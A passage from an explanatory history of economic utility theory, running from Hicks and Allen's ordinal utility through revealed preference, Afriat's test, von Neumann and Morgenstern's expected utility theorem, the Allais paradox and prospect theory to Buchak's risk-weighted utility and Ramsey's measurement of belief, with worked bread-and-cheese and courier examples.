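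John Hicks and Roy Allen, both then at the London School of Economics, thought Pareto had never worked through the consequences of his discovery. If only the order matters, marginal utility has no definite size either. Under the first function, a shopper with four wedges of cheese gains 4 units of utility from every extra loaf. Under the second, each loaf adds less than the one before. Whether the same person's marginal utility for bread is constant or diminishing therefore depends on which function the economist chooses.

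Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a small unit of another. For the shopper with six loaves and four wedges, it is two thirds of a wedge per loaf under either utility function. This is also the rate set by the shop's prices, since the £2 that buys a loaf would buy two thirds of a wedge. If the two rates differed, the shopper could gain by buying more of one good and less of the other.

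Diminishing marginal utility also needed a replacement. Hicks and Allen assumed that the more bread a person has already given up for cheese, the more cheese it takes to replace the next loaf. For a shopper with four loaves and six wedges, two more wedges make up for losing one loaf, but it takes another four to make up for losing a second. Without such a rule, a purchase that satisfied Jevons's condition might be the worst way to spend the money instead of the best. Hicks and Allen admitted that assuming the rule held everywhere was a serious step, but defended it as reasonable until someone produced facts against it.

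Some older ideas did not survive the change from measured pleasure to a ranking. Pareto and Edgeworth had defined two goods as complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and as competitive if it lowers it. If x is the amount of bread and y the amount of cheese, the utility functions u = xy, u = log x + log y and u = −1/(xy) all rank baskets in the same order. But more cheese raises the marginal utility of bread under the first function, leaves it unchanged under the second and lowers it under the third, so whether the goods count as complementary depends on which function is used to represent the same preferences.

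Pareto's result proves that utility can't be measured from purchases whose results are known, though Hicks described it as a demonstration that utility can't be measured at all. If someone could reliably report that one improvement in their life mattered more to them than another, an economist who trusted such reports could use this further information to narrow down the numbers that could represent that person's utility. Edgeworth had objected that theories of taxation and of settling industrial disputes needed measurable utility. Hicks replied that economists could keep those theories as special cases that depend on an ethical assumption, which seems a more honest way to present them.

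### What happened to Bernoulli's formula

Averaging utilities requires more than a ranking, as cubing the courier's utilities showed, so the shopper's two functions can rank baskets identically and still disagree about gambles. Suppose the shopper can choose between two loaves and two wedges for certain, and a coin toss that gives either one of each or three of each. The coin toss has the higher expected utility under u = xy, 5 against 4, but the certain basket does under u = log x + log y, 1.39 against 1.10. Even years of the shopper's grocery bills could not show which answer is right, because both functions predict the same bills.

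Bernoulli had claimed that each doubling of a person's fortune adds the same amount of utility. To an ordinalist, this means only that more money is better than less, and Cramer's square root or the amount of money itself would give the same ranking. Bernoulli's formula could still be correct, but ordinal theory gave economists no reason to average his numbers rather than any others in the same order. Hicks and Allen said that the theory of risk badly needed the new logic of choice, but they left it aside.

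### Revealed preference

The American economist Paul Samuelson thought even indifference curves relied too much on what goes on in people's heads. In 1938 he proposed dropping the concept of utility and starting from purchases alone. His condition was that if a person buys basket A when they could have afforded a different basket B, they never buy B when they can afford A. He later described the purchase of A as revealing a preference for A over B.

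In symbols, suppose the person buys basket A at prices p and basket B at prices q, and let p·B be the cost of B at prices p. If p·B ≤ p·A, then q·A > q·B. Anyone with a list of prices and purchases can check this condition without asking the buyer anything.

Samuelson's condition compares baskets two at a time, so with three or more goods it can fail to rule out a circle in which a person reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule out circles of any length. A person whose demand meets the stronger condition, along with some technical ones, behaves as if maximising an ordinal utility function. Samuelson had tried to do without utility, but his work led economists back to it as a summary of consistent choices.

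### When a ranking has no utility function

With finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function. Those conditions are not enough when quantities can vary continuously, as with bread and cheese. In 1954 the French economist Gerard Debreu proved that, for ordinary baskets of goods, adding continuity is enough. Continuity means that if a series of baskets converges on basket A, and every basket in the series is at least as good as basket B, then A is also at least as good as B. The same must hold for "at most as good".

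If a person always prefers more of both goods, the function is simple to build. Any basket can be compared with baskets containing equal amounts, t, of bread and cheese. As t rises from zero, these baskets are at first worse than the given one and eventually better. Because preferences are continuous, some t in between makes them exactly as good, and that t can serve as the given basket's utility. For the shopper's six loaves and four wedges, t is √24, or about 4.9.

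Debreu's example of a ranking with no utility function orders baskets of goods as a dictionary orders words. Someone with these lexicographic preferences always wants the basket with more bread, and considers the cheese only if the bread is equal. The ranking is not continuous, because a basket with no cheese and slightly more than six loaves is better than one with six loaves and four wedges, however small the extra slice, but a basket with exactly six loaves and no cheese is worse.

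No utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose one did. For each quantity x of bread, the basket (x, 2) would have a higher utility than (x, 1), so there would be a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different quantities of bread couldn't overlap, because any increase in bread outranks any amount of cheese. Every gap would contain at least one fraction, so each quantity of bread would have a fraction of its own. But the possible quantities of bread form a continuum, and Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that a continuum has more members than there are fractions.

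The failure depends on bread being infinitely divisible. If bread comes only in whole loaves, and nobody can have more than 99 wedges of cheese, then u = 100x + y represents the dictionary ranking, where x is the number of loaves and y the number of wedges. Someone who won't give up any of one good for any amount of another may still have a utility function when the options are limited, though it will give the first good a much larger weight.

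### Afriat's test

Houthakker's condition concerns what a person would buy at every possible set of prices, but economists have only a finite list of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether such a list is consistent with maximising a utility function. In Hal Varian's later version of the test, one basket counts as at least as good as another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and as strictly better if the other cost less. A list fails if a chain of these comparisons leads from a basket back to itself and includes at least one strict step. Afriat proved that if a list passes, there is a utility function that every purchase on it maximises, given the prices and the amount the person spent. If the list fails, no such function exists, assuming the person would always have some use for leftover money.

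Three weeks of shopping provide a list that passes:

| Week | Loaf | Wedge | Basket | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £3 | 6 loaves, 4 wedges | £24 |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | 4 loaves, 6 wedges | £24 |
| 3 | £2 | £2 | 6 loaves, 6 wedges | £24 |

In week 3 either of the earlier baskets would have cost £20, so the third basket strictly beats both. The third basket would have cost £30 in week 1 or week 2. The first would have cost £26 in week 2, and the second £26 in week 1. Neither of the first two baskets beats another, so there is no circle.

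Afriat's proof also gives a recipe for the utility function. Here one result is to take the smallest of three numbers:

2x + 3y − 24, 3x + 2y − 24, 2x + 2y − 19

The baskets score 0, 0 and 5. In week 1 the shopper had £24, so 2x + 3y − 24 was at most zero for every basket they could afford, and none of those baskets could score higher than the one they bought. The same argument works for the other weeks.

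The function u = xy also fits all three purchases, but it ranks some other baskets differently. It gives twelve loaves and one wedge a utility of 12, below the first week's 24, while Afriat's function gives them 3, above the first week's 0. The shopper could not have afforded twelve loaves and one wedge in any of the three weeks, so the purchases don't show which function is right. A finite set of purchases may therefore not fully determine even the order of preferences.

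A list fails if, for example, the shopper buys three loaves and six wedges at week 1's prices, then six loaves and three wedges at week 2's. In each week, the basket the shopper buys costs £24 and the other basket would have cost £21. No utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

A shopper who always spends the whole budget can't fail the test if prices never change, because a basket that costs more on one day costs more on every day. The test is demanding only when prices change enough that the shopper could have afforded some of the baskets they bought on other occasions. A shopper can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a change in tastes between weeks. Economists have run such tests on households and laboratory subjects, and researchers have more recently tried them on chatbots.

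Hicks and Allen assumed that indifference curves have a particular shape, and were prepared to give up this assumption if facts went against it. Afriat's result implies that purchases at fixed prices could never have contradicted it, because whenever any increasing utility function fits a list of purchases, so does one whose indifference curves have that shape.

### What choices leave out

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued from the 1970s onwards that choices alone do not reveal what a person values. People sometimes act from duty or loyalty rather than do what they would enjoy, and an observer who reads every choice as a preference can't distinguish the two. In one of his later examples, a guest takes nothing from a fruit basket with only one apple, but takes that same apple when there is a second. By Samuelson's standard, the guest has revealed a preference for nothing over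 the apple and then for the apple over nothing. The behaviour makes sense, because the guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

Many economists reply that their theory was never about what people value. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument bluntly in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In their view, saying that someone prefers an option means only that they would choose it, and describing their choices with a utility function implies nothing about their happiness. The theorist can account for the guest's manners by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different outcomes, as in Broome's reply about the cars.

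That reply is good enough for predicting purchases, although describing the outcomes correctly requires knowing about the manners, which a record of who took which fruit won't explain. It creates a further problem when economists give advice. If "preferred" means only "chosen", showing that people would choose a policy does not show that it would make them better off. An economist who adds up what residents would pay for a new road and calls the total their benefit is using utility in something closer to Bentham's sense, and needs a separate reason to think the residents choose what is good for them.

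## 1944–1979: Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the evidence against it

Ordinal utility works for shoppers, who know what they will get for their money, but not for poker players, who have to bet without knowing the outcome. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist, faced this problem in Princeton while writing *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their book founded game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

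Suppose two players each put down a covered coin and then uncover them. If both coins show heads, the second player pays the first a large prize. If both show tails, the second pays a small prize, and if they differ nobody pays anything. A first player who always showed heads would soon stop winning, because the second would learn to show tails, so the first player should choose at random. If the large prize is worth twice as much as the small one, heads should come up one time in three. The first player then wins ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ on average against heads and ⅔ × 1 = ⅔ against tails, so the opponent gains nothing by guessing. If the large prize is worth four times as much, heads should come up one time in five. The player ranks the results in the same order in both cases, so a ranking alone isn't enough to determine how to play.

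In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what conditions a person's preferences among lotteries must meet for numerical utilities to exist. Measuring every outcome in money would also have produced numbers, but a beggar and a banker would then have had to value each gamble alike. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their conditions in the first edition and printed the proof in the second, in 1947.

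### Four conditions

Textbooks now usually list four conditions. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are required of any ranking that numbers can represent. To state the other two, let L, M and N be any lotteries, and let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
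- Independence: the agent ranks L at least as high as M if and only if it ranks pL + (1 − p)N at least as high as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above zero.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no odds could compensate for them. Most people prefer two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death. Continuity implies that they would give up a certain pound for a gamble that pays two pounds but carries some tiny chance of death. This seems unreasonable, although people do cross busy roads to save a pound.

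Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. Suppose a courier prefers the certain route to the railway crossing. The dispatcher then announces that a coin toss will decide whether the courier gets the day off or has to drive. If the courier must pick a route before the toss, they should still pick the certain one, because the day off is equally likely whichever route they pick.

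*A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) reproduces the 1944 list, which looks rather different. It has conditions on ranking, conditions on how ranking and mixing fit together, and two algebraic rules for combining probabilities, but no separate independence condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated lotteries that a person finds equally good as the same object, so they could swap one for another inside a larger lottery without stating this as an assumption. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash each stated the condition explicitly in 1950, as *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* documents.

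### The proof

Suppose the number of possible outcomes is finite. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent can rank them from best to worst. Call the best b and the worst w. Assume the agent strictly prefers b to w, since otherwise all the outcomes are equally good and can have the same utility.

First, the agent prefers a greater chance of b. Suppose one lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of b and another gives a 60 per cent chance, and both give w otherwise. We can line them up so that both give b in 60 cases out of 100 and w in another 30. In the other ten cases, the first lottery gives b and the second gives w. By independence, the agent ignores the 90 cases they share, and since it prefers b to w, it prefers the first lottery. The same argument works for any two probabilities.

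Second, by continuity, each outcome x has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. There is only one such probability, because the agent prefers a lottery with a higher chance of b. Let u(x) be the utility of x, so u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

Third, take any lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Replace x₁ with its matching lottery over b and w. By independence, the agent finds the new lottery exactly as good as the old one. Do the same with x₂ and the rest. Only b and w now remain, and the total probability of b is

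p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery is therefore as good as a chance of b equal to its expected utility. Since the agent prefers a greater chance of b, it ranks all lotteries by expected utility. The converse is also true: anyone who ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function satisfies all four conditions.

For the courier, b is a 20-minute delivery, w is a 60-minute one, and the matching chance for 30 minutes is 0.9. Suppose a third route, the ring road, takes 20 minutes with probability 0.3, 30 minutes with probability 0.5 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2. Replacing the 30 minutes with a 0.9 chance of 20 minutes makes the total chance of a 20-minute delivery 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The ring road is slightly worse than the crossing, which takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8, and both are worse than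 the certain 30-minute route, whose matching chance is 0.9. Ramsey's method of measuring utility assumed that the courier values gambles at their expected utility. The theorem derives this from the four conditions, so anyone who doubts it now has to say which condition the courier should break.

The third step also assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many draws produce them. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw might object. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their system had no room for a "specific utility of gambling", and thought that anyone who seriously tried to add one would see how hard it was.

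### What is fixed and what isn't

Setting u(b) to 1 and u(w) to 0 was only for convenience. Let v be any other function whose expectation gives the same ranking of lotteries. Since the agent finds x exactly as good as its matching lottery,

v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]·u(x) + v(w)

So v is just u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added, as on any interval scale.

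The courier's 0.9 is not an amount of pleasure, though to economists who had spent decades getting rid of measurable pleasure, numerical utility looked like a return to Bentham. One courier might name that figure because a half-hour delivery is almost as pleasant as a fast one, while another might find it only half as pleasant but hate gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

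The theorem also does not make it meaningful to add utilities across people. Suppose Ann's utilities for two policies are 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0 and 1. The policies have equal totals. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but it raises the second policy's total to 10 while the first's stays at 1.

### Samuelson changes his mind

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, both at the University of Chicago, were among the first to apply the theory. In 1948 they noted that the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and explained this with a utility curve for money that flattens in some places and steepens in others. Samuelson was unimpressed and thought there was "as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal" (*Samuelson & Expected Utility*, 2017).

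Samuelson wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950 (Moscati 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). Heukelom reads Samuelson as comparing the theory, in one of these papers, to the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. Friedman, Savage and Marschak argued with Samuelson by letter from May to September.

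Economists had a respectable reason to doubt independence. The value of bread depends on whether there is butter to go with it, so the value of one prize in a lottery might depend on the other prizes. The analogy fails because people eat bread and butter together, but nobody receives two outcomes of the same lottery. *The Early Debates* considers a traveller who prefers Paris to London and is offered lotteries by two travel agencies. The first gives a ticket to Paris or vouchers for London theatres, and the second gives a ticket to London or the same vouchers. The vouchers seem to go better with the London ticket, but that is no reason to prefer the second lottery, because the traveller will get either a ticket or the vouchers, never both.

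According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, a sentence in one of Savage's letters finally persuaded Samuelson. Savage wrote that "any sane preferer" would choose one action over another if its consequence was at least as good in every possible event and better in at least one.

Savage's principle seems obvious, but it implies the independence axiom if consequences can themselves be lotteries. Suppose a person prefers L to M. One action gives L if a fair coin lands heads and N if it lands tails, while another gives M on heads and N on tails. The first action is better on heads and equally good on tails, so by Savage's principle the person should choose it. This is the independence axiom for p = ½, and a biased coin gives the other cases. The argument assumes that the value of L on heads does not depend on what the person would have received on tails.

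By 1952 Samuelson had become a firm supporter of the theory, and that October *Econometrica* published a symposium on it that he had organised. Savage, like Friedman, first defended the theory largely by its success in explaining behaviour. He later argued instead that its axioms were reasonable, a position he could maintain even if evidence showed that people break them.

### Poker dice at Harvard

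If utilities come from choices among gambles, an experimenter should be able to measure them and use the results to test the theory. Suppose someone is indifferent between $600 and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.6 and $500 otherwise. If $500 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, then $600 has utility 0.6. Suppose the same person is indifferent between $1,000 and a 0.2 chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, which gives $10,000 a utility of 5. They should then be indifferent between $600 and a 0.12 chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise, since 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. Friedman and Savage proposed this kind of test in 1948. Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician who had worked with both of them during the war, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, carried one out. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes the experiment in detail.

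From February to May 1949, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gambled with a dollar they received at the start of each session. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of poker dice, such as a pair of sixes, and an amount of money. Subjects could decline the bet or roll five dice, winning the amount if they beat the hand and losing five cents if they did not. The experimenters told them the odds. The chance of winning ranged from two in three for the easiest hand to just under one in a hundred for the hardest, and the prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

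For each hand, Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize M that made a subject indifferent between rolling and declining. They varied the money and kept the odds fixed, because they thought people understood money better than probabilities. Subjects did not always give the same answer to the same offer, so the experimenters took a method from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone and counted a subject as indifferent on accepting a gamble half the time. They set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of losing five cents at −1. If p is the chance of winning, indifference then means that

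p·u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p

With a hand that a subject beats one time in six, M, the smallest prize for which the subject will play, has a utility of 5. Someone who maximised expected money would accept 25 cents. A subject who required 40 cents would have a utility curve that flattens as the sums rise. Seven hands gave seven points on each subject's curve.

Mosteller and Nogee could draw a curve for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten, as Bernoulli would have expected, and the guardsmen's tended to steepen. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated gambles, in which subjects faced two hands at once and the winnings depended on whether they beat one or both. They admitted that the predictions "are not so good as might be hoped", but thought the general direction was right.

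Friedman and Savage found grounds for "mild optimism" in this, but critics doubted that bets with a five-cent stake had much to do with serious decisions. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, raised a deeper difficulty when he found that bettors act on probabilities that differ from the true ones. If so, a single choice has two unknowns, the utility of the prize and the probability the subject assigns to winning it, and Mosteller and Nogee's equation can't separate them. In 1954, Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to solve this problem at Stanford by finding an event that subjects would treat as an even chance. Subjects didn't treat even heads and tails that way, so they used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the rest. Like Mosteller and Nogee, they concluded that utility was measurable. Moscati finds that economists then largely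 forgot the psychological difficulties until the 1970s.

### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais thought the theory was wrong about rational people as well as about ordinary ones. He argued against it at a conference in Paris in May 1952, where Friedman, Savage, Marschak and Samuelson all defended it. His best-known argument consists of two choices. The first is between

- A: 100 million francs for certain
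- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01

and the second is between

- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, and nothing otherwise
- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, and nothing otherwise.

According to Heukelom, 100 million francs was about $285,000 in 1952 at the exchange rate Savage used. Many people choose A because they would rather be rich for certain than risk getting nothing. They also choose D, because 10 per cent and 11 per cent feel much the same and D's prize is five times as large.

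No utility function fits both choices. Write u(500), u(100) and u(0) for the utilities of the three results. Choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

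0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

which is the opposite. No assumption about how much people value money can help, because the utilities could be any numbers at all.

Savage himself first chose A and D. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how he changed his mind after imagining the four options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In millions of francs, they pay:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
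|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, A and B pay the same amount, and so do C and D. Savage concluded from his sure-thing principle, his version of independence, that he should consider only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D. He asked himself whether he would rather have 100 million for certain or ten chances in eleven of 500 million, chose the certain sum, and switched from D to C. He felt that he had corrected an error, though his original choice still had some appeal to him.

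Allais still thought the last column mattered, even though it is the same for both options, because it determines whether 100 million is certain. A cautious person can reasonably value certainty for its own sake and care much less about a rise in the chance of winning from 10 to 11 per cent. Savage's table makes the column easy to ignore, but it doesn't prove that a rational person must ignore it.

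Psychologists tried to settle the matter by testing whether people still make Allais's choices after thinking about them. Kenneth MacCrimmon, in work published in 1968, showed business executives written arguments for both patterns and then interviewed them. They moved towards the axiom, but the interviewer may have talked them into it. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects read both arguments and choose again, without an interview. Seventeen made Allais's choices. In a second experiment, new subjects rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then choose as Savage recommended. On this evidence, reflection does not lead everyone to change their choices as Savage did, but it is also hard to claim that reflection favours Allais.

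Another defence is to include regret in the description of the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 100 million might be worse than simply getting nothing. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2. Before any regret, B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01 and A is worth 1, so A becomes the better choice if regret lowers the utility of drawing ticket 1 below −1. D still beats C by 0.12 to 0.11. This description is fair for people who would feel such regret. But as with the cars and the apples, a theorist who adds such feelings whenever the theory fails is no longer testing it.

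### Kahneman and Tversky's matching problems

By the 1970s the argument had moved from what a rational person would do to what people actually do. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff pairs of hypothetical choices, designed so that anyone maximising expected utility would answer both in the same way. The sums are in Israeli pounds; a typical family's income was then about 3,000 a month. Each gamble otherwise pays nothing.

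| Riskier option | Chose it | Safer option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 | 18% | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2,500 with probability 0.33 | 83% | 2,400 with probability 0.34 | 17% |
| 4,000 with probability 0.80 | 20% | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 65% | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 35% |
| Lose 4,000 with probability 0.80 | 92% | Lose 3,000 for certain | 8% |
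| Lose 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 42% | Lose 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 58% |

The first two rows are Allais's problem with smaller prizes, and the second row removes a 0.66 chance of 2,400 from both options in the first. The fourth row divides the probabilities in the third by four, from 0.80 to 0.20 and from 1 to 0.25. If u(0) = 0, choosing the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), so the same person should choose 3,000 again. People may differ in how they value money, but if they all maximised expected utility, the share choosing 3,000 would be the same in both rows, apart from chance variation. Instead, it fell from 80 to 35 per cent. The last two rows repeat the third and fourth with losses, and most people reversed their choices, gambling to avoid a certain loss.

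Kahneman and Tversky also presented the choice in the fourth row as a two-stage game. The game had a 0.75 probability of ending in the first stage. Players who reached the second stage received either 3,000 or a 0.8 chance of 4,000, depending on which they had chosen before the game began. The overall probabilities of winning were again 0.25 and 0.20, but this time 78 per cent chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the stage common to both options, which Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect. People's choices were consistent with independence in the two-stage game but violated it when the same probabilities were presented as a single lottery. The proof's assumption that only the final probabilities matter therefore fails to describe how people choose.

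In another pair of problems, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a certain 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between the same final results, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 per cent took the certain option, and in the second 69 per cent gambled. Expected utility theory is consistent with these choices only if the gain or loss itself is part of the outcome. Bernoulli's version, in which people care about their final wealth, can't explain them.

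Kahneman and Tversky built their alternative around these patterns. In prospect theory, people first simplify the options, for instance by ignoring what they share, and then judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A value function v takes the place of utility. It flattens for larger gains and also for larger losses, and is steeper for losses than for gains, so that losing £100 hurts more than winning £100 pleases. Decision weights w(p) take the place of probabilities. People give small probabilities too much weight and most others too little. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, the value is

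V = w(p)·v(x)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted curves to the choices of 25 graduate students. Their median estimates imply that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that 4,000 has 1.288 times the value of 3,000. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 get weights of 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261. If 3,000 has a value of 1, a 0.8 chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.782, so most people should prefer the certain 3,000. A 0.2 chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.336, while a 0.25 chance of 3,000 is worth 0.291, so the preference reverses, as it did in the experiment.

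The 1979 version of prospect theory weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose an option that was worse in every respect. To avoid this, Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and discard such options before evaluating the rest. The 1992 version removes the problem by making the weight on a result depend on the chance of doing at least that well (or, for losses, at least that badly). The theory on its own still does not determine the reference point that separates gains from losses. If a worker expects a £500 bonus and gets £300, a modeller could treat the £300 as a gain or a loss, and one who decides after seeing how the worker behaves can make the theory fit many different behaviours.

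Because many famous findings in psychology had failed to replicate, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 problems in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems that prospect theory depends on. The effects were often smaller than in 1979 and varied between countries, and the choices were still hypothetical. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed the experiments on Allais's problem in 2022 and called the effect fragile, because it appeared mainly with large imaginary prizes. People do break the axioms, but an economist can't assume they will in every choice with real money.

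### Could Allais have been right?

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends Allais's choices as rational without appealing to regret or to mistakes about probability. In her view, a person has to decide how much each outcome is worth, how likely it is, and how much weight to give to the better possibilities within a gamble. Expected utility theory requires weighting them by their probabilities. Buchak thinks people may reasonably weight them differently, with one person caring more about the worst that could happen and another about the best, just as people may differ in what they want.

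Her formula for a gamble with two outcomes, in which the better one has probability p, is

REU = u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)]

where REU is risk-weighted expected utility and r is a function, running from 0 to 1, that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of improvement counts for only a quarter of its value. With more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

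For Allais's options, let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 2. The cautious person gives A a value of 1. B offers a 0.99 chance of at least 100 million and a 0.10 chance of 500 million, which adds another 1 to the utility, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, and the person narrowly prefers A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the person prefers D to C. The arithmetic resembles the 1992 version of prospect theory, but this person knows the odds exactly, and Buchak's r does not describe a distorted view of them.

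One reply is that such a person can't stick to a plan. Suppose they choose A, and the organiser then draws a ticket and announces only that its number is 11 or lower. Ten of those eleven tickets pay 500 million under B, so B is now worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to this person, while A is still worth 1. If the organiser allows a change, they will switch to B, even though they preferred A before the draw and knew this announcement might come. The announcement only ruled out the tickets above 11, which pay 100 million under either option. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would have chosen B from the start and kept it.

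Buchak can answer that a sensible person foresees the switch and plans for it, or commits to A in advance if possible. Both answers have drawbacks. A person who expects to switch may have to accept a plan they think second-best, and would sometimes pay not to hear the announcement. Defenders of independence regard that as a sign of irrationality, and some add that a trader could exploit the change of mind with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person poorer. Buchak sees it as part of caring about a gamble as a whole, and the two sides disagree about whether caring in that way is rational.

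Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, raises a different difficulty. People face many risks over a lifetime, and it seems arbitrary to judge each one by itself. Take an even bet that gains 3 units of utility or loses 1. Its expected utility is 1, but for Buchak's cautious person its value is −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0, so they have no reason to accept it. Suppose they will face a hundred independent bets like this, and that the gains and losses add up. Judged together, the bets are worth about 89 units to the same person, against an expected utility of 100, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Someone who looks at their life as a whole will therefore act much like an expected utility maximiser. If they judge each bet separately, they will have no reason to accept any of them, even though they regard the whole series as excellent.

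This is a good reason not to be cautious about small, frequent risks. It is a weaker reply to Allais, whose prizes were large enough to outweigh nearly everything else that would happen to a person's finances. Nobody gets a hundred chances at 500 million francs, so a person who draws ticket 1 can't expect later draws to make up for it.

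## 1954–1965: Savage's theory of utility and subjective probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents who already know the probabilities. In most choices, like that of the courier who is new in town, the probabilities aren't known, so the agent has to rely on degrees of belief, which are hard to measure. The courier might turn down a bet that pays £10 if the crossing is open because they doubt it is open or because they don't care about £10, and a single choice doesn't show which.

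Knight thought that beliefs about one-off events could not be measured, because people form them by unconscious judgement. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes defined the probability of a conclusion as the degree of belief in it that the evidence justifies. He held that many such probabilities have no numerical value, and that some cannot be ranked against each other either. In *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, Zappia (2022) finds the two positions remarkably close, although Keynes went further than Knight in working out how to reason with non-numerical probabilities.

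### Ramsey's neutral proposition

Frank Ramsey replied to Keynes in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. He could not perceive the logical relations on which Keynes's probabilities depended, so he proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. To separate belief from desire, he used an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth the person does not care about in itself.

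Suppose a banknote is in the dispatcher's drawer, and the courier does not care whether its serial number is odd or even. An experimenter offers the courier two gambles. One gives a 20-minute delivery if the number is odd and a 60-minute delivery if it is even, and the other gives the reverse. The courier prefers 20 minutes to 60 but has no preference between the gambles, and so must think odd and even equally likely. The experimenter has now measured the courier's degree of belief in each as ½, without knowing how much the courier values anything.

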